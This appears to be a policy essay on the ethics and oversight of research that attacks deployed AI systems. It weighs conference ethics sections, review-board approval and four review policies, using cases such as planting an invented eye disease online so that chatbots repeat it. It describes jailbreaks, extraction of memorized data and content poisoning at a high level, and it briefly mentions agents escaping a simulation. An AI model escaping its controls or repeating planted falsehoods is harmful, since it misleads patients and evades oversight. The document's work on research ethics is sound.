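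In its 2027 call for papers, USENIX made the ethics appendix optional but strongly encouraged authors to include one. Reviewers still evaluate the ethics of every submission, and the chairs can still reject a paper on ethical grounds. USENIX refers authors to the 2026 guidelines. It expects that established research approaches will usually need little analysis, which leaves more effort for work with new or substantial risks. The first decisions under the relaxed rule were due on December 3, 2026, so it is too early to know what difference the change makes.

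A jailbreak in a private account probably counts as an established approach by now, unlike planting medical falsehoods on the web. The drawback is that authors must recognize which kind of work they are doing. One person Hantke and colleagues interviewed said the papers with the worst problems are "the ones that don't realize that ethics is applicable". Requiring everyone to write an appendix was partly meant to catch those authors.

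### ACM CCS and NeurIPS

According to the 2026 ACM CCS template, a board's approval is "neither strictly necessary nor always sufficient to demonstrate ethical conduct". The template requires an ethics section only in papers that raise ethical concerns, such as those involving user data or "real-world vulnerability analysis". The second category would cover most attacks on deployed AI systems. ACM CCS follows the 2026 USENIX policy for details, so the two conferences applied much the same standard to these papers that year.

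An author who planted false medical advice could answer "N/A" to the NeurIPS checklist question about review board approval. The author could still discuss the effects on patients under other checklist items, which cover a paper's possible effects on society. ACM CCS would expect the same author to explain the risks and how the team had reduced them, regardless of what a review board had decided.

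Smaller conferences sometimes borrow rules from larger ones. *Ethics and Etiquette*, for the 2025 Financial Cryptography and Data Security conference, states that its guidelines are "taken or adapted from IEEE S&P".

### A stakeholder analysis of the bixonimania experiment

Osmanovic Thunström did not have to write such an analysis for her experiment with an invented eye disease. The table below applies the USENIX method to her experiment, using the types of stakeholder that Davis and colleagues list in their guide.

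| Stakeholder | Possible harm | Precaution | Remaining risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| People who ask a chatbot about sore eyes | A false diagnosis, and perhaps a delay in finding a real illness | The invented disease was mild | Nobody could identify them or correct the answer they had received |
| People who can't easily see a doctor | The same, with less chance that someone notices the mistake | The invented disease was mild | They had more reason to rely on the chatbot |
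| Doctors and medical researchers | Citing a disease that doesn't exist | Jokes and an open admission in the preprints | People who cite a paper without reading it would miss both |
| The preprint server and blog host | Staff time and lost trust | The preprints were easy to recognize as fake on a close reading | The hosts had not agreed to take part |
| AI providers | Staff time and bad publicity | The experiment put little load on their systems | They had no chance to correct the answers early |
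| People who spread false health claims | They gain a method to copy | The method was already fairly obvious | The experiment showed that it works |

An American review board would probably have considered none of these rows, because it would have found that the study involved no human subjects. Even a board with authority over the study would probably have had to leave out the last row, which concerns long-range effects, whereas USENIX asks about those effects directly.

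The next step is to look for a safer method. The team could have put the fake papers in a private collection of documents and connected a chatbot to it. That would have shown whether the model repeats what it reads, but only a live experiment could show whether a company's own systems would find the papers on the open web and trust them. The live experiment could still have used fewer web pages and had a fixed date for taking them down.

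USENIX lets authors reach a decision by weighing harms against benefits, by treating people's rights as limits, or by doing both. The two approaches may lead to different conclusions here. The likely harm of a mild, invented disease was small and the finding was useful, which favors going ahead. But the patients had a right not to be misled about their health, and nobody asked for their consent. When the approaches conflict, USENIX expects authors to explain which one they followed and why. An author could probably defend exposing patients for a few weeks this way, but not for two years.

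The form covers the decisions to start and to publish, but not the decision about when to stop, which the planted-content case also needed. Davis and colleagues partly address this by recommending at least two rounds of analysis, one when the researchers first set their goals and another when they work out the detailed design. For planted content, a third round would be worthwhile as soon as a chatbot repeats the falsehood.

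### What researchers think of conference review

Hantke and colleagues wanted to know what conference ethics rules are supposed to achieve and whether they work. They analyzed 99 calls for papers from the four leading conferences, the oldest from 1998, along with 37 review forms. Between April 2025 and January 2026, they interviewed ten senior researchers, most of whom had chaired a program or ethics committee, and ten junior ones, mostly doctoral students.

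Nearly all interviewees gave more than one purpose for the rules. The most common were preventing harm to outsiders and making researchers more aware of ethics. They broadly agreed that conferences need the power to reject unethical work, even when the results are important, but thought authors should usually get a chance to explain first.

Mandatory ethics sections were more divisive. More than half of the interviewees said writing one helped them reflect on their research. But a program chair said "almost anyone I've talked to hates it", mostly because of rejections over formalities. When USENIX Security introduced the requirement in 2025, it rejected more than 20% of first-round papers, mainly for lacking the section. Some junior researchers admitted to copying text from other papers or having a language model write it. Half of the interviewees complained that the guidelines change every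 year.

The interviewees also rated possible reforms on a five-point scale. Writing guidance for particular research methods and adding outside ethics experts to the committees each scored 4.6. USENIX Security had already tried adding experts in 2025, when it paired philosophers with technical reviewers. A single committee for all four conferences scored 4.0, though many doubted that it was practical. A badge for papers with especially thorough ethics sections scored lowest, at 2.45.

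These scores are probably too high, because Hantke and colleagues told participants to ignore feasibility, and researchers who care about ethics were more likely to agree to an interview. Twenty people also can't represent the field, but their disagreement is informative because many of the senior interviewees had run the system themselves.

Hantke and colleagues recommend keeping the ethics section mandatory, with a short checklist that researchers with low-risk papers could use to exempt themselves. They also want the conferences to agree on shared rules, and have started a public wiki to work on them. USENIX Security had made its section optional by November 2026, when their paper was due to appear at a conference.

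### Inconsistent judgments

One person told Hantke and colleagues about a paper that one leading conference had rejected on ethical grounds and another had accepted. A 2025 study by Sri Ramulu and colleagues, who interviewed 24 researchers, helps explain how this happens. Most of the researchers had never received formal ethics training. They had learned their standards from supervisors and colleagues, and often relied on instinct.

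Reviewers also bring assumptions from their own countries. An apparently American reviewer thought one participant's study was unethical because the reviewer assumed that students share rooms, which they didn't at that university. Another participant criticized colleagues who insist that ethics is clear-cut, yet object to an attack on an American company's firewall and approve of breaching China's national one. Similarly, a committee could easily judge an attack on DeepSeek more leniently than one on ChatGPT.

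The interviewees disagreed about what to do with a finished study that raises serious concerns. One wanted to reject such papers instantly. Another thought everything should be published, within certain regulations, because even a mistake is "a lesson learned". Several opposed publication when it would itself do harm, for example by revealing confidential information.

Some variation between decisions is reasonable because the facts differ. A thousand prompts could be harmless to a large provider but expensive for someone who runs a chatbot alone. Different outcomes for the same paper are harder to defend, and authors learn little from them because committees rarely publish their reasoning. Both research teams suggest publishing more of this reasoning, and Hantke and colleagues favor releasing anonymized rejection decisions.

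### Does conference review come too late?

Critics object that conferences review a study only after the research is done. One interviewee in a study by Sri Ramulu and colleagues called this reactive approach "pretty fundamentally broken".

A committee has more influence over the harm from publication, but that influence is limited. USENIX allows authors to post a paper online while it is under review, so a jailbreak may be public long before the committee objects. Hantke and colleagues add that suppressing a result can lead another team to repeat the experiment and the harm it caused.

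Defenders of conference review reply that researchers plan for the rules they expect. A doctoral student who needs a paper at a leading conference has a strong reason to avoid an experiment that would get it rejected. Some evidence supports this. Paschal Amusuo, one of the researchers who wrote the stakeholder guide, told Help Net Security, in *Cybersecurity research is getting new ethics rules*, that he used to think about risks only when writing the paper. He said the new rules "push us to consider impacts much earlier, such as at the planning ...". Someone who had submitted to USENIX Security in 2025 told Hantke and colleagues that they had thought more about ethics than for any other conference, and that they now use that analysis as a starting point.

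Authors learn the formal rules quickly. USENIX Security rejected 245 papers for breaking its submission policies in the first round of 2025, and 105 in the second. But the drop shows only that more authors followed the instructions, and a last-minute section written by a language model would also comply. Nobody seems to have measured whether teams now run different experiments. Many of the researchers interviewed in 2025 said they had dropped ideas for ethical reasons, but they didn't generally credit conference rules. The reply also depends on authors being able to predict the rules, which is difficult when they change every year.

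Conferences also have no control over work published elsewhere. Such work can still endanger the public, since a criminal can use a working jailbreak wherever it appears. Two of the people Hantke and colleagues interviewed weren't worried about this, because a paper in a minor venue has "basically no impact" and does little for a career. That may discourage an ambitious academic, but many people who attack AI systems never submit to a conference. The bixonimania experiment became widely known through a report in *Nature*, and companies and hobbyists can publish on their own websites.

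The reply therefore works best for academics who want to publish at a leading conference and know that their project raises ethical questions, but it does little about researchers who don't notice such questions.

### Review before the work begins

Two senior researchers told Hantke and colleagues about a conference service that answered authors' questions about ethics before they submitted. It closed because few people used it, and those who most needed advice may not have realized they needed it. Some junior researchers would like to consult a committee while planning a study, but at least four senior ones thought the committees couldn't handle the extra work.

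Stanford University's Ethics and Society Review, which began in 2020 with a grant program for AI research, avoids the problem of low interest by withholding funding until researchers complete the review. Applicants write a statement describing the risks their project poses to society and how they will reduce them. A panel of faculty members from different disciplines reads the statement and can ask for changes. Unlike a review board, the panel considers harm to people who are not research subjects.

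In 2021, Michael Bernstein, Margaret Levi and their co-authors, who helped create the review, published results from its first year. Of the researchers who answered their survey, 58% felt the process had influenced the design of their project, and all were willing to go through it again. The panel most often raised concerns about harm to minority groups, the choice of people to involve in the research, possible misuse of the results, and who was represented in the data.

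The survey was small, so the true share who felt an influence could plausibly be anywhere from 37% to 77%. Researchers may also have answered favorably because they needed the body's approval to get their funding. Even so, the survey is better evidence of projects changing in advance than anyone has produced for conference review.

Before the first blog post went up, a panel like Stanford's could have asked the bixonimania team for a removal date. But such a panel can review only projects that need its money, and attacks on AI systems, such as a blog post about an invented disease, are often very cheap.

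## Arguments for and against requiring board approval

A university could require its researchers to get a review board's approval before they attack a deployed AI system, even if the study has no human subjects under the federal definition. Unlike a conference committee, the board would see the plan before anyone could get hurt, and it could refuse permission. The argument for such a rule has three premises and a conclusion:

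1. Some attacks on deployed AI systems put people at risk without their consent.
2. Researchers judge the risks of their own work poorly.
3. An independent check before the work starts would reduce the harm at an acceptable cost.
4. Researchers should therefore have to get such attacks reviewed first.

The argument for requiring approval holds only if all three premises are true of the same attack. If a study endangers strangers but the team has already taken every sensible precaution, review only delays the work. The argument also supports review by anyone independent and competent, and a university's existing board may not be both.

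### Risk to people who never agreed

*The Menlo Report* accepted the premise about consent when it proposed reviewing anything with "human-harming potential". *Ethical Behavior in Cyberspace Research* (Murray, 2015) argues that the traditional rules miss such work because they mainly address direct studies of people, whereas online security research deals with data, so researchers often have limited awareness or oversight of the human risks.

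This premise applies best to planted content, because anyone who asks a chatbot a related question can receive the falsehood. It applies to extraction when the memorized passages contain personal details, since the people described never agreed to let a research team read them. It applies less clearly to the Clemson team's rule-breaking voice apps, which involved any human vetters and the few customers who might have come across them. It barely applies to a jailbreak in a private account until somebody publishes the method.

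The premise also needs a threshold, because people routinely put each other at some risk, for example by driving. The Common Rule sets the threshold at minimal risk, but specialists disagree about what counts as minimal. *Case study on communicating with research ethics committees about minimizing risk* describes a panel of review board experts who considered studies that use existing records without contacting anyone. One panelist wrote that sensitive, identifiable data might count as more than minimal risk "in some conservative institutions" and as minimal risk in others. An extraction team would face the same uncertainty.

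### Researchers as judges of their own work

Zhang, Liu and colleagues surveyed 248 people who work in security, most of them in China, for *Ethics in Security Research*. Of the respondents, 53.6% said they had used their own judgment to identify the ethically sensitive parts of their projects, and 21.4% had relied on an outside body such as a review board. About 40% had trouble telling whether their projects carried ethical risks. Only 6% said their institution had a board that could guide security research.

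In *Ethical Testing in the Real World* (2020), Albert, Delano and colleagues examined seven papers on hats, clothing and glasses designed to hide the wearer from computer vision systems. None mentioned consent procedures or formal approval, although people had to wear the items. Only one, whose team had pointed infrared lights at someone's face, discussed possible harm to the wearers. Albert and colleagues suggest that some researchers may have tested the items on themselves or their friends without thinking of these people as participants. They consider it unethical to skip the review board and then make general claims about how such attacks work in the real world.

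This evidence is weaker than it looks, because a researcher who is unsure whether a project is risky may be more careful than one who feels certain, and Zhang and colleagues didn't test whether anyone's judgment was wrong. Some researchers also restrain themselves. One told Sri Ramulu and colleagues that they had changed an internet scan because it might have crashed fragile old network equipment. Another consulted network operators, lawyers and senior colleagues before a very large scan. Several had dropped ideas they couldn't find an ethical way to carry out. However, these researchers had volunteered to be interviewed about ethics, so they are probably more careful than average.

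The more persuasive reason to doubt researchers' judgment is that they want the result. In the bixonimania experiment, leaving the material about the invented eye disease online could produce a second finding. A reviewer with nothing to gain from that finding would have been more likely to insist on a removal date.

### Whether review prevents harm

There is little evidence, even in medicine, that review boards prevent harm. GAO's *Institutional Review Boards* (2023), a report by Congress's auditors, found that the two federal agencies overseeing about 2,300 boards had never assessed how well the boards protect people. One difficulty was the lack of validated measures. OHRP, one of the two agencies, aimed to do only three or four routine inspections a year.

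GAO told the agencies to bring experts together to look for better measures of effectiveness. SACHRP (2023) gave its advice that October, and other meetings followed. GAO then closed the recommendation as implemented, even though HHS had not adopted any new measures.

*A Scoping Review of Empirical Research Relating to Quality and Effectiveness* (Nicholls, Hayes and colleagues, 2015) found 198 studies of ethics review, none of them a controlled trial. The studies mostly examined how committees are organized and how quickly they work. Only seven looked at research participants, whom review is supposed to protect.

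*Reimagining Human Research Protections for 21st Century Science*, which calls the system "deeply and inherently flawed", cites a study by Lidz and colleagues of 104 board reviews at 10 large medical institutions. The boards asked for changes to the consent document in 88% of cases. But when a study carried more than minimal risk, 21% of reviews didn't cover ways to reduce it, and half of the reviews didn't compare risks with benefits. This is a bad sign for planted-content studies, which have no consent form, because their review would depend on the topics that boards sometimes skip.

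*Institutional Review Board Assessment* offers a good defense of boards. Measuring the harm they prevent would require a comparison group exposed to research without any review, which would be very difficult or impossible to arrange. Even a study that skipped one board would take place among researchers used to being reviewed, so the comparison would underestimate the effect of the whole system. Few proposals today are obviously unethical, and boards do much of their good by making acceptable studies safer.

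Most studies that attack AI systems never go before a board, so an unreviewed comparison group already exists. If some universities began requiring review, outsiders could compare their researchers' precautions with those taken elsewhere, such as how often researchers set a date for removing material they plant. This wouldn't measure harm directly, but it would be better evidence about the effect of review than medicine has.

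The claim that review reduces harm without burdening research too much currently rests mostly on judgment about particular cases. The boards that considered the Linux patches and the Encore censorship measurements decided that neither involved human subjects, so those cases provide little evidence of what a full review would have achieved. The claim is plausible for planted content, because a few small changes, such as a removal date and a public correction, could spare many people harm. It is much less plausible for jailbreaks, because those studies carry little risk for a board to remove.

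### Inconsistent decisions

If board approval is required, boards will also treat similar studies differently. *Applying the institutional review board data repository approach to manage ethical considerations* describes research from 2007 and 2013 in which identical medical education proposals went to boards across the United States. The boards disagreed about what type of review the proposals needed and what had to change, and some took much longer than others. After approval, boards also interpret the same regulation differently. According to *Implementation of single IRB review for multisite human subjects research*, "prompt" reporting of an unanticipated problem may mean 24 hours at one institution and ten days at another.

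Defenders reply that ethical problems are hard and committees are small, so some variation is normal. That is a fair defense when two boards want different wording in a consent form, but it is less convincing when one board fully reviews a study and another decides that a very similar study is outside its remit, as happened with the Clemson apps and the Linux patches. A university could avoid much of this inconsistency by listing the types of attack that need review, instead of asking each board to decide again what "about whom" means.

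### Boards without technical expertise

Researchers told Sri Ramulu and colleagues that most boards can't advise on highly technical designs and usually don't review them in detail. Boards may also struggle to judge a study's benefits. *Flying Blind* reports that members of US boards don't systematically assess the scientific merit even of clinical trials, and that some feel unqualified to. They will probably also find it hard to tell whether another jailbreak paper would add useful knowledge to the many already published.

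Oversight by academic departments, which Michael Oakes preferred after the Linux study, would bring in people who understand the technology. But they would be reviewing their own colleagues, and the department's reputation depends partly on those colleagues' papers and grants.

The federal rule allows boards to invite outside specialists to help, but those specialists may not vote (eCFR). Cornell University's chief information security officer regularly attends board meetings (Report on Research Compliance, 2024). A university can also appoint a security researcher as a full member, since the rule sets a minimum of five members and no maximum.

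A better reply is that the most useful questions about a risky attack aren't very technical. Anyone on a board can ask who might see the planted material, how long it will stay up, and how the team will correct it. The board needs an expert to notice what the application leaves out. One researcher told Sri Ramulu and colleagues that some authors give a board as little information as possible to get approved easily.

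### The rule on long-range effects

The most serious legal objection comes from section 46.111(a)(2) of the federal regulation, under which a board weighing risks "should not consider possible long-range effects of applying knowledge gained in the research". The regulation gives effects on public policy as an example. Much of the danger in an attack study comes from people who read the paper and copy the method, so this rule could stop a board from considering the main risk.

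It also makes the comparison of risks and benefits lopsided, because the same paragraph tells boards to weigh risks against "the importance of the knowledge that may reasonably be expected to result". A board that followed both instructions strictly would count the knowledge from a new jailbreak as a benefit but ignore how criminals might use it.

The rule sensibly prevents a board from blocking a study of policing or immigration because its members dislike the policies that the findings might support. It also prevents a board from refusing a jailbreak study because the results might make lawmakers more or less likely to regulate AI.

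The regulation doesn't define "long-range", so how much the rule excludes depends on how a board reads the term. A criminal can copy a published prompt the day it appears, while a change in public policy may take years, so a board could reasonably call the copying a short-range effect and consider it. The rule also governs only the approval of research that the federal policy covers. A university that chose to review attacks outside that policy could write its own criteria and tell the board to consider the effects of publication.

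Even under a strict reading, the rule makes little difference for attacks that plant content, because most of the harm happens during the experiment. For extraction attacks, the board could still consider what the team does with strangers' data, but perhaps not what happens when others repeat the attack. For a jailbreak in a private account, the board would have almost nothing to consider. The Clemson study falls between these cases because its apps could have reached customers during the experiment, and its paper showed dishonest developers how weak the vetting was.

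### Delay

A provider can replace a model within weeks, so a jailbreak that works when the researcher applies may no longer work when the board replies. If the flaw is dangerous and criminals already know about it, the delay also leaves the public exposed for longer.

One researcher told Sri Ramulu and colleagues that waiting three months for a board is a common problem. Published review times are usually shorter. Indiana University's *Research Compliance Activity and Turn-Around-Time (TAT) Summary Report* gives the university's medians alongside national medians from the main US accreditor of research protection programs. The table compares these with figures from the University of Michigan (2024) board for health and behavioral sciences and from the Icahn School of Medicine at Mount Sinai's *ISMMS 2024 Annual Dashboard Report*.

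| Median days to a decision on a new study | Exempt | Expedited | Full board |
|---|---|---|---|
| National, 2022 | 10 | 18 | 42 |
| Indiana University, quarterly medians, July 2024 to March 2025 | 9 to 13 | 17 to 22.5 | 14 to 39 |
| University of Michigan, fiscal 2024 | – | 18 | 61 |
| Icahn School of Medicine at Mount Sinai, 2024 | – | 62 | 59 |

Review times vary a lot between institutions and over time. Michigan's full committee took a median of 157.5 days in fiscal 2022, and at Mount Sinai the expedited procedure was slower than the full one in 2024. Institutions may also measure review time from different start and end points. The University of Minnesota's *IRB Performance & Metrics* notes that the accreditor changed its definition starting with its 2024 figures, so later national medians won't be directly comparable with those for 2022. There are no separate figures here for security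 research, which boards know less well than medical and social studies.

Boards can work faster when they want to. *A snapshot of U.S. IRB review of COVID-19 research* describes how some prioritized pandemic studies, held extra meetings or set up special panels. For attacks on AI, the most practical solution is to approve a method once and treat the addition of each new model as an amendment. The federal rule allows expedited review of minor changes, and Indiana approved amendments of all kinds in a median of two to five days.

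A standing approval has a limit, because switching to a much more capable model is not a minor change, as the UK AI Security Institute's incident showed. It would suit ordinary chatbots better than agents that can act on the open internet.

Delay is also a poor argument against reviewing planted content. A full board review takes a median of six weeks nationally, which is short compared with the two years that bixonimania stayed online.

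### Attackers who face no check

Criminals won't apply for approval, and neither will most hobbyists. Dolan (2025), in *LLM red teamers*, describes interviews with 28 people who try to make language models fail, often out of curiosity. Companies also face few checks. Albert and colleagues wrote in 2020 that industry lacked even basic structures for research ethics, and that Facebook's internal review board and Google's advisory council had failed.

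A rule for universities would bind people who are already more likely than most to report flaws and protect data. It might also push some research toward companies, where the public would learn less about it.

The usual reply is that other people's freedom to cause harm doesn't excuse a university for doing the same. Researchers use public money and their institution's name, and readers trust their results partly because of both. This reply works well for planted content, since a university shouldn't mislead patients just because swindlers do.

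The case for requiring board approval is weaker for jailbreaks. If thousands of people are already trying to get past a chatbot's refusals, one more careful attempt adds little risk, and an academic may be the only one who tells the provider. Making that academic wait for approval does almost nothing to protect the public. This objection justifies exempting mild attacks from the rule, but not dropping the rule altogether.

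### Approval in place of ethical thinking

Researchers may stop thinking about ethics once a board has approved their work. One person told Sri Ramulu and colleagues that approval shows "compliance with the common rule for federal funding" and doesn't mean the research community would consider the work ethical. Coleman and Bouësseau warn in *How do we know that research ethics committees are really working?* (2008) that regulation tends to make committees focus on form over substance. Conferences have already made the mistake of treating a finding of no human subjects as a sign that a study was acceptable.

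Some researchers have had the opposite experience. Another participant in the study by Sri Ramulu and colleagues said that boards sometimes ask for things the team hadn't considered, which gives "additional pushes towards more ethical thinking". Which effect is stronger probably depends on the questions in the review form. A researcher testing jailbreaks can quickly answer "no" if the only question is whether the study has human subjects, but would need to think more about a question on who the study could leave worse off.

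A review requirement also doesn't have to be the last check, since conferences can still examine the harms themselves.

### Protecting the institution

A board might refuse a study because it could embarrass or anger a powerful company. Vanessa McCaffery, who administers Cornell's board, said its members don't want to approve anything that might "cause a legal issue for participants or for the institution". A planned breach of a provider's terms of service is that kind of issue. *Human subjects protection issues in QUERI implementation research*, a 2008 article about health care research, warned that worries about local liability could lead boards to impose unnecessary standards.

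Under the federal rule, university officials may also reject a study that the board has approved, but they may not approve one that it has rejected. A company could therefore stop a study by complaining to the university's president, without persuading the board.

The rule requires at least one member from outside the institution and bars members from reviewing projects in which they have a conflict of interest. A board that rejects a study must give its reasons in writing and let the researcher respond. These protections address the conflicts of individual members, but they do little if the university itself depends on a company's donations or free computing. Relias Media's *Does Current IRB System Ensure Ethical Research?* cites a 2023 paper in *Nature Medicine* by Green and Rosenfeld, who call conflicts of interest in review boards a threat to ethical research.

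The best reply is that approval can also protect researchers, because a university that approved a study in advance will find it harder to abandon the researcher if a provider threatens to sue. It is uncertain which effect is stronger in practice, because the evidence is indirect. McCaffery described a general concern, not the refusal of a study that would test a company's chatbot. A university that requires review could reduce the danger by telling the board to ignore harm to a company's reputation and by publishing anonymized summaries of the board's refusals.

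### Four policies compared

A university or funder has roughly four options. It can require no review, require review of every attack, require review only when an attack could reach real users or their data, or offer expert advice that researchers need not follow. The table shows how each option would apply to the four cases.

| Attack | No review | Review of everything | Review triggered by real users or their data | Advice without a veto |
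|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jailbreak in a private account | Little is lost | A form and a wait, for very little protection | No review | Could help the team decide how much to publish |
| Extraction of memorized text | Strangers' privacy depends on the team | The board can require masking and deletion | The same, if personal details could appear | Can suggest masking and deletion |
| Planted content | Nobody can insist on a removal date | The board can set a date, require a correction or refuse | The same | Can suggest a date, but the team may ignore it |
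| Forbidden apps sent for vetting | Customers depend on the team's speed | The board can require warnings and constant monitoring | The same, because certified apps reach customers | Can suggest both |

**Requiring no review** adds no work for researchers and avoids every problem with boards. It is a reasonable policy for jailbreak research but a bad one for research that plants content. Contracts, hacking law and conference committees would still apply, but none of them would make a team remove a planted false diagnosis while the experiment is running.

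Some people support **review of everything**. The people Zhang and colleagues surveyed wanted institutions to set up boards and wanted any project that might raise ethical issues to be submitted to them. Donella Comeau, vice chair of the review board at Mass General Brigham, a Boston hospital system, has argued that boards need "real autonomy" and the authority to make AI researchers change their plans. She was speaking mainly about medical research, where most AI studies get no special attention and may count as minimal risk or exempt.

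Reviewing every study catches researchers who don't realize that their work is dangerous. A test of an AI agent with internet access might look like routine engineering to the people running it. But it also requires many forms about harmless studies. In nine months, Indiana finished reviewing 2,231 new studies, and about three-quarters of them were exempt. Adding every jailbreak study would give such an office more routine work, and reviewers who see fifty harmless studies in a row may not read the next one closely.

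**Triggered review** concentrates effort on the cases where all three premises hold. It resembles the test in *The Menlo Report* but is easier to apply because it depends on a fact, whether the attack could reach users or their data, instead of a general potential for harm. The trigger should cover any attack that could plausibly reach people outside the research team, including through a chatbot's answers. A trigger limited to *intended* contact with users would miss the agents that got out of a simulation by accident.

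The weak point is that researchers would have to decide whether their own study meets the trigger, and the case for review assumes that they judge such things poorly. A short questionnaire could help, with factual questions that are hard to answer wrongly:

- Will the attack place anything where people outside the team, or their AI systems, could find it?
- Could the output include a real person's private details?
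- Can the system being tested send messages or run code on the open internet?

If the answer to any of these three questions is "yes," the study would go to the board. A researcher doing ordinary jailbreaking could answer "no" to all three and start work the same day.

Triggered review, which is required only when a study meets certain conditions, would miss a jailbreak that is harmless to carry out but dangerous to publish. Studies that plant false content would also need a second review, with the first approval expiring once a chatbot repeats the falsehood.

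**Advice without a veto** takes the fewest resources of any form of review and could help researchers who have no review board. Zhang and colleagues cite the Tor Research Safety Board, which advises researchers who study the Tor anonymity network, as a model for other fields. Specialists in one kind of research can give more useful advice than a general committee, and a provider's complaint matters less when researchers don't need the advisers' permission.

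But advice only helps researchers who ask for it and take it. Few used the conference service that offered it, and the Zurich team behind the Reddit study didn't follow its committee's advice.

Triggered review seems the best of the four options for planted content, extraction and tests of app vetting, as long as security specialists have a vote. Jailbreak research needs only advice, mainly about publication. A provider or a specialist on the attack can judge whether a paper should leave out the working prompts, and the team can get that advice while the provider prepares a fix.
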